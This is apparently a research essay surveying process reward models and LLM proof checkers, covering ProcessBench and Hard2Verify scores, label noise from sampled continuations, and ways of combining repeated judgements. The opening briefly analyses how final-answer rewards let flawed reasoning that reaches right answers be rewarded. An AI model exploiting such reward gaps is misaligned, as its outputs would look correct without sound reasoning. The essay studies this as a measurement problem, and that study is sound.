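Final-answer rewards can still favour sound reasoning on average. If a solver gets 30% of its answers right, and 51.8% of those solutions contain wrong steps, then sound solutions make up 14.5% of its output, and all of them earn the reward. Flawed solutions make up the other 85.5%, and only 18% of them earn it. But the reward does nothing to discourage flawed solutions that reach the right answer.

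The incentive to reason carefully gets weaker if the solver becomes better at reaching correct answers without reasoning more carefully. If it got 90% of its answers right and 51.8% of those solutions still had wrong steps, about 82% of its flawed solutions would earn the reward. The 51.8% share would probably change during training, so this only shows how the incentive depends on accuracy.

One remedy is to let a checker filter the solutions that earn a reward. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), Claude judged that 26.3% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions with correct answers had flawed reasoning. The researchers then ranked the correct-answer solutions with a process reward model (PRM) and dropped the bottom half, which removed 65.9% of the flawed ones. Dropping half at random would have removed about 50%, so the PRM helped only a little. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with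 Rubric Rewards* (2025) replaces the final-answer reward with one based on a marking rubric.

The automatic step labels used to train many PRMs have the same weakness, since they depend on how often a model reaches the right answer when it continues from a step. For *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the Qwen team labelled 860,000 solutions both by this method and by having a language model judge the steps. They kept only the solutions on which the two methods agreed about where the error was, about 40% of the total.

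### Why experts disagreed more on harder problems

The next table shows the percentage of retained solutions in each group that the first three experts labelled identically, and the percentage that needed a fourth or fifth expert.

| Source | Flawed: first three agreed | Flawed: needed four | Flawed: needed five | Correct: first three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7 | 21.3 | 12.1 | 95.9 |
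| MATH | 59.4 | 24.4 | 16.2 | 91.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8 | 24.1 | 23.1 | 85.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 80.1 |

More than half of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions had at least one expert who disagreed with the final label, and more than a quarter had two.

Experts agree less often on flawed solutions partly because they have to choose the same step, whereas all experts who think a solution is correct give it the same label. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports agreement on the existence and location of errors separately for a small set of 18 model-written solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. They placed the error within one step of each other 64% of the time. If ProcessBench's experts behaved similarly, many of their disagreements were about where a mistake began.

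The agreement figures also give a rough human standard for checkers. When a solution needed four experts, one in four disagreed with the final label, and when it needed five, two in five did. For the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, the average share of dissenting labels is

$$0.256\times\tfrac14+0.266\times\tfrac25\approx 0.17.$$

The average expert therefore matched the final label on about 83% of the flawed solutions and 94% of the correct ones, for a balanced F1 of about 88. On GSM8K the F1 is about 94. These figures overstate how well a single expert does, because the experts' own labels helped decide the final ones and the calculation leaves out every solution on which they failed to agree. A checker that scores in the high 80s on the Omni-MATH portion thus already matches the labels about as well as a single expert who has the reference solution.

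### The missing hard cases

The solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded were probably not a random 30%. If each expert had the same chance of choosing the majority label on every solution, that chance would have to be about 61% for 70% of the solutions to get three matching labels out of five. The first three experts would then have agreed on about 32% of the retained solutions, but they actually agreed on about 66%. The disagreement must have been concentrated on certain solutions, which the rule tends to remove.

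Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may involve particularly hard problems, and suggest that some of these may have been beyond their annotators. The discarded solutions probably include long arguments with subtle errors, and others with a gap that some experts would accept and others wouldn't. Checkers would probably do worse on the long arguments, and there may be no right label to score them against on the disputed ones.

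Removing the solutions that experts could not agree on probably makes checkers look better than they are, especially on the harder sets. Judging by the first-round figures, the experts seem to have disagreed more often on Olympiad-level problems than on grade-school ones. If so, the harder sets lost more of their difficult cases, and checkers' performance falls more from GSM8K to Omni-MATH than the reported scores show.

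The effect on the 51.8% figure is less clear. Experts found it harder to agree on flawed solutions, so the discarded solutions with right answers may have contained wrong steps even more often than the retained ones. But whether a solution with only a disputed gap counts as flawed depends on how strict the reader is.

A lower discard rate doesn't necessarily mean better labels. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test of PRMs on logical and scientific reasoning, also has annotators name the first wrong step, and it discarded about 15% of its solutions. But it needed only two of three annotators to agree, whereas ProcessBench sends a solution with a 2–1 split to a fourth expert.

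### Are the labels right?

Zheng and colleagues warn that some error locations may be wrong, especially for Olympiad-level problems. Omni-MATH's problems and answer key have been audited in detail, but no audit of ProcessBench's step labels seems to have been published.

The best clue so far comes from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, who trained checkers on proofs in which a step counts as wrong if it lacks justification, even when the statement is true. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. On ProcessBench, their main 4-billion-parameter checker scored 8.1 points lower than one trained the same way on PRM800K, although it did better on the other four tests they used.

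Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think the different standards explain most of this gap. During a longer training run, the number of solutions in which their checker flagged a step before the one ProcessBench marks as the first error rose from 158 to 236 and then to 379. The checker may have become stricter about unjustified steps, which would fit their explanation, but it may also have raised more false alarms or found real errors the experts had missed. The training data also changed between the first two measurements, which makes the trend harder to interpret. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested their explanation, and suggest auditing the early flags to settle it.

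## ProcessBench: scores from grade school to Olympiad

ProcessBench uses the same task and scoring rule at four levels of difficulty, so it can show how a checker's accuracy changes as problems get harder. In December 2024, Zheng and colleagues published results for six PRMs and nineteen critic models. The scores below are balanced F1.

| Checker | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
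|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Skywork-PRM-7B was one of the better open PRMs of the time. Zheng and colleagues trained the second PRM by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on PRM800K, after removing every problem that also appears in ProcessBench. The other three are critic models. QwQ-32B-Preview and OpenAI's o1-mini were early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and GPT-4o was OpenAI's general model. All five are now old, and their scores are mainly of historical interest.

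Every checker in the table did worse on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K, but the drop ranged from 50 points for Skywork-PRM-7B to 11 for o1-mini. GPT-4o and QwQ did slightly better on Omni-MATH than on OlympiadBench, so the decline wasn't steady for every checker.

The separate accuracies show that the checkers failed in different ways.

| Checker | GSM8K, wrong | GSM8K, correct | Omni-MATH, wrong | Omni-MATH, correct |
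|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 61.8 | 82.9 | 14.0 | 41.9 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 53.1 | 95.3 | 29.8 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0 | 91.2 | 45.2 | 65.6 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 81.6 | 95.3 | 55.7 | 68.0 |
| o1-mini | 88.9 | 97.9 | 74.8 | 91.7 |

The PRM trained on human labels still accepted most correct solutions to Omni-MATH problems, but it located the first error in fewer than a third of the wrong ones. GPT-4o's false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 34%. Skywork-PRM-7B got worse at both accepting correct solutions and locating errors. On OlympiadBench it rejected 68% of the correct solutions, so even its rejections were weak evidence of an error.

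The accuracy figures in these tables set only an upper limit on how often a checker accepts a wrong solution, because a checker that rejects a wrong solution but names the wrong step also counts as inaccurate. o1-mini accepted at most 25% of the wrong Omni-MATH solutions, and probably fewer.

Being good at solving problems did not necessarily make a model good at finding errors. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a specialised mathematics model, averaged 45.5, while the general Qwen2.5-72B averaged 61.2. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted every correct GSM8K solution but located only 15.5% of the errors.

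### Labels from sampled continuations

Zheng and colleagues blamed the PRMs' weakness on hard problems partly on their training labels. Human step labels are expensive, so many PRMs learn from labels that a program makes with the help of known final answers. The best-known version of the method comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*:

1. Take a model's solution to a problem with a known answer, and cut it off after the step to be labelled.
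2. Have another model, the completer, finish the solution $N$ times from that point.
3. Compare the $N$ final answers with the known one.
4. Label the step correct if at least one answer matches (a hard label), or give it the share of answers that match (a soft label).

Wang and colleagues labelled the steps of about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, using eight continuations per step, and trained on the hard labels. They also labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With four continuations, the hard labels matched the human ones 86% of the time. Agreement fell with more continuations, which they attributed to wrong steps from which a continuation reached the right answer by chance.

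A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that the completer reaches the right answer from a certain step with probability $r$, independently each time. The step gets a hard label of "correct" with probability

$$1-(1-r)^N.$$

With eight continuations, a wrong step gets the label "correct" 57% of the time if $r$ is 0.1 and 83% of the time if $r$ is 0.2. The opposite mistake happens when the problem is too hard for the completer. If the completer succeeds only 5% of the time from a correct step, that step gets the label "wrong" with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%.

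Labeling a step by whether a model can reach the right answer from it should be fairly reliable on grade-school problems, because a capable model usually succeeds from a sound step and fails from an unsound one. On Olympiad-level problems, the model often fails from sound steps, and about half of the solutions with right answers in ProcessBench's Omni-MATH portion contained a wrong step. The labels are therefore a rather weak indication of whether a step is correct.

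*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* argues that a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, whereas sampled continuations estimate the chance of future success, which also depends on the model that continues. The Qwen team sampled eight continuations per step and varied how many had to succeed for the step to be labelled correct, from one to seven. The resulting PRMs got worse as this cut-off rose, presumably because a stricter rule mislabels more correct steps.

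Better completers may introduce another source of error. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes how reflection causes overestimation. A completer that revises earlier work can recover from a wrong step, which makes the step look correct. *R-PRM* (2025) also describes the labels as biased, noisy and computationally intensive to produce.

### The same solutions with different labels

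The best evidence that the labels matter comes from an experiment in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. The Qwen team labeled the same 860,000 solutions in two ways, once using sampled continuations and once using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge. They trained a PRM on each set of labels and compared both with PRMs trained on the Math-Shepherd data and on PRM800K.

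| Source of the step labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Continuations (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model as judge (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

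The PRM trained on labels from sampled continuations scored highest on GSM8K and by far the lowest on the Olympiad-level problems. Training on the same solutions with different labels reduced the drop between GSM8K and Omni-MATH from 54 points to 25. The PRM trained on human labels scored best overall with the least data, although those labels covered only MATH problems.

The weakness is greatest on solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. Among such solutions in the Omni-MATH portion, the PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data located the error in only three (1.2%), while the PRM trained on PRM800K located it in 28.2%.

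Anyone choosing a training method by best-of-$N$ results would have picked the wrong one. When each PRM chose among eight solutions per problem, the continuation-trained PRM averaged 65.9% over seven problem sets, compared with 65.3% for the judge-trained PRM and 64.9% for the human-trained one. The differences are small, and all three did slightly worse than majority voting.

The Qwen team trained its released checkers, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 72B, only on solutions where the two automatic methods agreed. When the team applied this filter to the 860,000 solutions, training on the remaining data, less than half of the total, gave about the same ProcessBench score as training on the judge's labels. The released 7B model scored far higher, averaging 73.5, against 56.5 for the human-trained PRM built on the same base model. On Omni-MATH, the scores were 66.3 and 44.3. The filter can't account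 for all of that gain. The amount of data probably matters too, since the team also ran experiments that filtered 3 million solutions down to 1.5 million.

Other researchers have tried to make labels from known answers more cheaply. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, do without continuations. They measure how much a step $s$ raises the probability that a model gives to the known answer $A$ to question $q$, and subtract the average rise for $M$ wrong answers $\tilde A_m$:

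$$\log\frac{p(A\mid q,s)}{p(A\mid q)}-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde A_m\mid q,s)}{p(\tilde A_m\mid q)}.$$

This took 84% less time than sampling eight continuations per step, and their efficiency figures imply a ProcessBench score about 25% higher. But the method still rewards movement towards a known answer. A wrong step that makes the right answer more likely would get a good label, so I don't expect the method to fix the problem with lucky steps.

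### Checkers that reason about each step

The PRMs discussed so far score each step without writing anything. A newer kind writes out an analysis of the step before judging it, which makes it more like a critic model. In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a checker that reasons in words, writes a short program to test the step, runs it, and gives a verdict after seeing the output.

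Zhao and colleagues also started their training labels from sampled continuations, but they compared the success rate after a step with the rate before it. If continuations succeed 60% of the time before the step and 30% after it, the ratio is 0.5, which is below their cut-off of 0.8. The step therefore counts as wrong, although it would almost certainly have counted as correct under hard labelling. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, then checked every step with words and code. They dropped any solution on which the two sets of labels disagreed, about 51% of the data, and trained on the remaining 23,000 examples. Because the trained checker's reasoning varies from run to run, they could also average several judgements of the same step. With this averaging, the 7B version scored higher than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B.

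Even these checkers judge a step without reading what follows. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) also gives the checker the later steps and its own verdicts on the earlier ones. The checker then assesses whether the step fits what came before, whether later steps make reasonable use of it, whether it is valid in itself, and whether it serves the original problem. According to the paper, this helps with solutions that take a detour and then correct it, because a checker that reads only up to the current step may mistake the detour for the first error.

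In their analysis, the checker without the later steps located the first error in 49.2% of cases, named the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%. Almost three quarters of its failures therefore came from naming the wrong step. Adding the later steps cut the share of wrong-step answers to 15.7%. If other checkers fail in similar proportions, ProcessBench's accuracies on wrong solutions greatly understate how well they reject bad work.

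The next table gives balanced F1 for the Qwen PRMs and for the reasoning checkers as Zhang and colleagues report them.

| Checker | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's 7B PRM | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen's 72B PRM | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| R-PRM-7B | 80.7 | 76.9 | 63.8 | 60.1 | 70.4 |
| GenPRM-7B | 73.7 | 77.9 | 71.8 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
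| GPRM-4B | 73.1 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 75.1 | 74.3 |
| GPRM-14B | 74.7 | 79.3 | 73.9 | 75.3 | 75.8 |

GenPRM and GPRM score about the same on grade-school and Olympiad-level problems, partly because they do badly on the easy ones. GPRM-14B located 62% of the errors in GSM8K solutions and 73% of those in Omni-MATH solutions. There are only 207 wrong GSM8K solutions, so each checker's accuracy on them has a standard error of about 3 points, but the gap is probably too big to be chance. One possible reason is that mistakes in word problems are often misreadings, which a check of the calculation won't reveal. Nobody seems to have tested this.

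### Do harder problems make checkers fail?

The four portions of ProcessBench differ in more than difficulty, so the 2024 scores do not by themselves show that checkers fail because the mathematics gets harder.

One difference between GSM8K and Omni-MATH is how often a flawed solution still reaches the right answer. This happens in 7 of the 207 flawed GSM8K solutions (3%) and 259 of the 759 flawed Omni-MATH solutions (34%). Suppose a hypothetical checker is given every answer, accepts all solutions that reach the right one, and locates the first error in 80% of the rest. Its balanced F1 would be 87 on GSM8K and 69 on Omni-MATH, even though it was equally good at finding errors on both.

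This explains very little of the drop, at least for PRMs. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* reports accuracy on flawed solutions that reach the right answer. Subtracting these results from the totals gives the accuracy on flawed solutions with wrong answers.

| Checker | GSM8K, wrong answer | Omni-MATH, wrong answer | Omni-MATH, right answer but wrong step |
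|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 62.0 | 14.4 | 13.1 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 53.5 | 30.6 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.0 | 54.8 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 80.5 | 65.0 | 64.5 |

With the right-answer cases removed, Skywork-PRM-7B still falls from 62% to 14%, and the largest Qwen PRM from 80.5% to 65%. Within Omni-MATH, all four located errors about as well whether or not the final answer was right. A wrong answer shows that a solution contains an error, but not where it is. Some PRMs do seem to react to the answer itself. In solutions chosen from eight candidates, Skywork-PRM-7B and three others gave their lowest score to the last step more than 40% of the time. That can help them choose a solution, but it gets no credit on ProcessBench unless the first error is in the last step.

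The choice of threshold is another possible explanation for the drop. Skywork's PRMs score each step, and Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on GSM8K, which put the other portions at a disadvantage. They also reported results with the best threshold for each portion, which raised Skywork-PRM-7B from 22.9 to 27.1 on OlympiadBench and from 21.0 to 23.1 on Omni-MATH. Its accuracy on correct Omni-MATH solutions rose from 41.9% to 58.1%, but it located hardly any more errors. The threshold therefore accounts for about 2 of the 50 points lost between GSM8K and Omni-MATH.

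Longer solutions also give a checker more chances to raise a false alarm. Skywork-PRM-7B accepted 82.9% of correct GSM8K solutions, which average 5.1 steps. If a false alarm is equally likely at every step, that implies a rate of about 3.6% per step. At that rate, it would accept about 76% of correct Omni-MATH solutions, which average 7.4 steps. It accepted 41.9%, so its false-alarm rate per step must have been higher on Omni-MATH too.

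The experts' disagreements over the labels suggest that a single expert would score a balanced F1 of about 94 on GSM8K and 88 on Omni-MATH. That is a drop of 6 points, even though the experts had the reference solution, while o1-mini dropped by 11. Some of o1-mini's drop is probably disagreement about where an error begins, rather than a failure to follow the mathematics.

Harder problems make most checkers less accurate, and neither the final-answer clue nor the threshold fully explains the effect. But I think the reading badly overstates it, because Olympiad problems do not by themselves cause a 50-point drop. The experiment with two sets of labels on the same solutions shows that a large part of the drop in continuation-trained PRMs came from labels that become unreliable on hard problems. The drop for the best checker of 2024 was about a fifth as large as Skywork's.

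### The 2026 plateau

In October 2026 Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran several current models on all 3,400 solutions. Each score is averaged over the four portions and, except for o1-mini's, over three runs.

| Checker | Average balanced F1 |
|---|---|
| o1-mini (Zheng and colleagues, 2024) | 87.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on PRM800K | 83.0 |
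| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 74.3 |

A small open model with no special training now matches GPT-5.6 Sol on ProcessBench, and none of the 2026 models reaches o1-mini's score from two years earlier. The 2026 models are very unlikely to be worse at mathematics than o1-mini. GPT-5.5, an earlier model in the same series as GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO, and most of the ProcessBench solutions contain mistakes made by much weaker models.

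Prompting is one possible explanation. Zheng and colleagues asked critic models to review the solution paragraph by paragraph and return the number of the first wrong one. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked the checker to label every step and to treat every step after a mistake as wrong too. A perfect checker would do equally well on both tasks, but a real one might not. Answers in the wrong format also count as failures. GPT-5.6 Sol ran through OpenAI's Codex command-line program, which puts its own instructions before the prompt, and this may explain part of why it scored 5 points below the Claude models.

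Such details can matter a great deal. QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 71.5 when Zheng and colleagues took a majority vote over eight responses, and 49.1 when they used a single response, always choosing the most probable next word. Voting can't explain o1-mini's lead, because o1-mini's score comes from single responses, but a 3-point difference between two prompts would be unremarkable.

The checkers may also apply a different standard of proof than the experts did. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues explain their own checker's weak result on ProcessBench this way. The 2026 prompt leaves out ProcessBench's more lenient rule on missing justifications. A model that requires a justification for every claim would score lower because it would reject some solutions that the experts accepted and place the first error too early in some wrong ones.

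The result for the 4B model partly fits this. Training on PRM800K raised its score by 8.7 points, while the same amount of training on their stricter labels raised it by only 0.6. But PRM800K's labellers were also strict in a way, since they could mark even a true statement negative. The 4B model may have gained more from the kind of solution it saw, since ProcessBench's short solutions resemble those in PRM800K, as Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues point out. Training another copy of the 4B model only on final answers raised the share of validation problems it solved from 30.0% to 47.5%, but lowered its ProcessBench score from 74.3 to 71.2.

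Label errors could explain why no checker gets much above 88. A single expert scores roughly 91 on average across the four portions, about 6 points above the Claude models. But label errors don't easily explain why the newer models score below o1-mini, since o1-mini was scored against the same labels. They could explain it only if the newer models are losing points for finding real mistakes that both the experts and o1-mini overlooked, which is possible.

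I suspect that the labels determine the score at which the leading models level off, while the prompt and the standard of proof determine how those models rank. Two fairly small experiments would test this. One is to run o1-mini with the 2026 prompt, or a Claude model with the 2024 one. The other is to have mathematicians reread the solutions on which several leading models agree with each other but not with the label. A score of 85 corresponds to roughly 500 disputed solutions out of 3,400, and the mathematicians would have fewer than that to reread.

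## Hard2Verify: frontier models' solutions to recent Olympiad problems

The mistakes in ProcessBench come from models that are now weak, and most of its problems have a final answer. Hard2Verify, which Pandit and colleagues released in October 2025, uses stronger solvers, newer problems and a stricter standard for counting a step as correct.

### 80 problems and 500 hours of marking

The 80 problems come from ten Olympiad-level sources that became public between July 2024 and July 2025. Of these, 39 are from the 2023 and 2024 IMO shortlists, the candidate problems that the organisers publish a year after each contest. Another 12 are from the Putnam, and the rest are from the 2025 IMO, the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad and national contests in Britain, Canada, India and the United States.

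GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution to every problem, without web search or code. Pandit and colleagues prompted them for a detailed proof with each step between tags, so the division into steps is the models' own. The researchers then dropped solutions that were garbled or that packed everything into a few long steps, which left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total.

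Fifty-two annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labelled every step with access to the official solution. Each solution went through one round of marking and three of review. Marking took 90 minutes on average and reviewing 63, or about 510 hours for the whole set. The annotators could use the internet, mathematical software and language models. Such help is practical for problems this hard, but if they relied on a model's opinion, the labels may favour checkers that share that model's mistakes. The paper doesn't report how often annotators disagreed, so there is no human standard like the one that can be estimated for ProcessBench.

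The annotators accepted 1,080 steps (58%) and rejected 780. The published percentages imply that 42 of the 200 solutions are correct throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 made 72 of the attempts and wrote 4 of the correct solutions.

### Steps that rest on a mistake

Under the marking rules, a step that depends on an earlier mistake is wrong even if its own reasoning is sound. The annotators also had to check that the conditions of any theorem held, and that a case followed "by a similar argument" when the solver claimed it did. If a proof left out a case, they rejected the step that stated the conclusion.

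A flawed solution has 4.9 wrong steps on average, and many of these probably inherit their error from an earlier one. A checker that finds the original mistake can reject every step that depends on it, while one that misses it will tend to accept those steps too, because nothing else is wrong with them. The 780 wrong steps therefore carry much less information than 780 separate mistakes would. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) allowed for this by resampling whole solutions instead of steps. Its 95% confidence intervals for a single checker's balanced F1 extended about 3 to 7 points either way, so a small difference between two checkers on this set is weak evidence that one is better.

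### Problems without an answer to remember

Of the 200 solutions, 157 (78.5%) are to open-ended problems. A checker that judged only by remembered answers would do well on the MATH portion of ProcessBench, but on Hard2Verify it would usually have no answer to compare. Even on the other 43 solutions, knowing the answer wouldn't show which steps were wrong.

Pandit and colleagues published the labelled solutions encrypted to keep them out of training data. The problems and their official solutions are public, though, so newer checkers may have learned a correct proof. A memorized proof helps a checker less than a memorized answer would, because a valid solution can use a different method from the official one.

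### Three tasks

Hard2Verify scores checkers in three ways. In the step-level task, the checker labels every step. The whole-solution score uses the same labels and counts a solution as rejected if the checker rejected any step. In the first-error task, the checker gets a separate prompt and must give the number of the earliest wrong step. The table shows results for five of the 29 checkers that Pandit and colleagues tested. The first two columns are percentages of steps, and the rest are balanced F1.

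| Checker | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Steps | Whole solutions | First error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5 | 61.7 | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5 | 22.1 | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |

GPT-5's balanced accuracy on whole solutions was 89.7%, still higher than the 81% to 86% that four leading models scored when Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested them in October 2026.

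The Qwen PRM's first-error score is less than half its ProcessBench average of 78.3. Its whole-solution score is better but misleading, because the PRM rejected 78% of the flawed solutions but located the first error in only 28%, so most of those rejections were for the wrong reason. It also rejected 44% of the correct solutions. These figures are rough. Pandit and colleagues used 100 of the solutions to choose the PRM's threshold, and the percentages are consistent with a test on the other 100, of which only 18 were correct.

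### Accepting almost every step

The 23 critic models in the study each accepted between 84% and 98% of correct steps, but the share of wrong steps they rejected ranged from 79% for GPT-5 down to 10% for Llama-3.3-70B. Weak critics fail on this set because they accept nearly everything. Llama accepted about 95% of all steps, and in the first-error task it located the error in 2 of the 158 flawed solutions. Its balanced accuracy on that task was still 49.4%, because it accepted 41 of the 42 correct solutions.

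The errors that critics accept are often gaps in an argument. Pandit and colleagues give an example from the 2023 IMO shortlist. In that problem, a solver has to find all sequences of positive integers $a_1,a_2,\ldots$ for which some polynomial $P$ satisfies

$$P(a_n)=a_{n+1}a_{n+2}\cdots a_{n+k}\quad\text{for every } n\ge 1.$$

In one problem, the polynomial $P$ must have degree $k$, leading coefficient 1 and non-negative integer coefficients. In one step of its solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as the same polynomial, with matching coefficients. The annotators rejected the step, but Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted it without mentioning the generalisation from a single point.

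The error shows up in a small case, where $k=2$ and the sequence starts 1, 2, 3. Then $P(1)=2\times 3=6$. Both $(x+1)(x+2)=x^2+3x+2$ and $x^2+5x$ fit this value, but at $x=2$ they give 12 and 14. The proof needs a further argument to rule out the second polynomial, and a checker has to notice that this argument is missing.

In the other example, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases and left one out, and Seed-OSS-36B again accepted the step.

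This leniency may come partly from a bias towards accepting steps, not only from weak mathematics. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, noticed that when Qwen3-8B wrongly accepted a step, its written check often repeated the mistake instead of redoing the calculation. They suspected the model was already likely to accept the step before it started writing. To test this, they recorded the model's internal activity at the paragraph break before each check. They averaged the activity that preceded correct rejections, subtracted the average for wrong acceptances, and added the difference at the paragraph breaks while the model checked new solutions.

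The model then caught more errors but accepted fewer correct solutions, and a similar change in the other direction had the opposite effect. So a checker's strictness can be adjusted without training, but making the same adjustment for every solution reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. To reduce both kinds, Zhou and colleagues first had to estimate whether each solution was correct, then use that estimate to choose the direction of the adjustment.

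### Longer reasoning and repeated runs

Checkers do much better when they reason for longer. Changing the reasoning setting from low to high raised step-level balanced F1 from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20B, from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B, and from about 76 to about 86 for GPT-5.

Pandit and colleagues also tested whether many short judgements could give the same benefit. They ran gpt-oss-20B 32 times on each solution at low reasoning effort, drew between 4 and 16 of those runs at random, and took a majority vote on every step. The score barely changed. They suggest that checking a proof is a sequential task, so several quick readings can't replace a careful one.

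Later results suggest that the voting rule was a large part of the problem. Suppose a checker notices a certain error in 30% of its runs, independently each time. A majority of nine runs will catch the error only 10% of the time, which is worse than a single run. If one flag is enough to reject the step, nine runs will catch the error 96% of the time, but they will also raise more false alarms. If each run has a 5% chance of rejecting a correct step, at least one of the nine will reject it 37% of the time.

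Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested this rule on whole proofs, rejecting a proof if any run found a flaw. On Hard2Verify and two other sets, performance improved steadily with more runs. In a preliminary test on one of the other sets, majority voting made almost no difference. Their most efficient version checks the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error.

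Wang and colleagues compared several ways of combining step-level judgements on Hard2Verify. Majority voting caught only 38% to 63% of the wrong steps, because the runs seldom flagged exactly the same ones. Pooling every step that any run flagged produced most of the available gain. They also had the checkers discuss their findings before a final verdict. Three runs of gpt-oss-120B scored 82.3 after discussion, 13 points above the best of the three alone, at a cost of about six cents per solution. Discussion did better than pooling for four of the six groups of checkers and worse for the other two. Its main advantage may be that it removes duplicates and contradictions from the report.

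Pooling the results of several runs still causes false alarms. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight pooled runs of GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the wrong steps. When the model first rewrote each proof as self-contained blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then checked the blocks separately, it found about as many errors and wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof.

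One of the errors it caught resembles Gemini's. A solution proved that a set could not contain both $d$ and $-d$, then used this in a later lemma as if it meant that all the non-zero members had the same sign. The set $\{1,-2\}$ satisfies the first condition but not the second. The mismatch is easier to see with the two statements side by side in one short block than in a long proof.

### Asking about every step

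A checker's score for finding the first error also depends on the prompt. A researcher can ask for the number of the first wrong step, or ask for a label on every step and take the first one marked wrong. The table compares the balanced F1 from the two prompts.

| Checker | Asked for the first error | Asked to label every step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 62.8 |
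| gpt-oss-120B | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 45.3 | 57.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.3 | 38.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 45.2 | 33.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.5 | 7.3 |

Labelling every step helped 12 of the 23 critics, including most of the stronger ones, and hurt the other 11. Pandit and colleagues think the longer task makes a capable model inspect each step more closely. The stronger critics' gains make it less likely that the every-step prompt explains why the leading models of 2026 scored below o1-mini on ProcessBench, although the two benchmarks and their exact prompts differ.

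With the every-step prompt, GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions. Judging from its scores, it named the annotators' first wrong step in 107 of these and a different step in the other 41. It was therefore much better at recognising flawed work than its first-error score suggests, because that score also depends on locating the error. Some of the 41 may be reasonable disagreements about where a mistake begins.

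### Errors by stronger solvers

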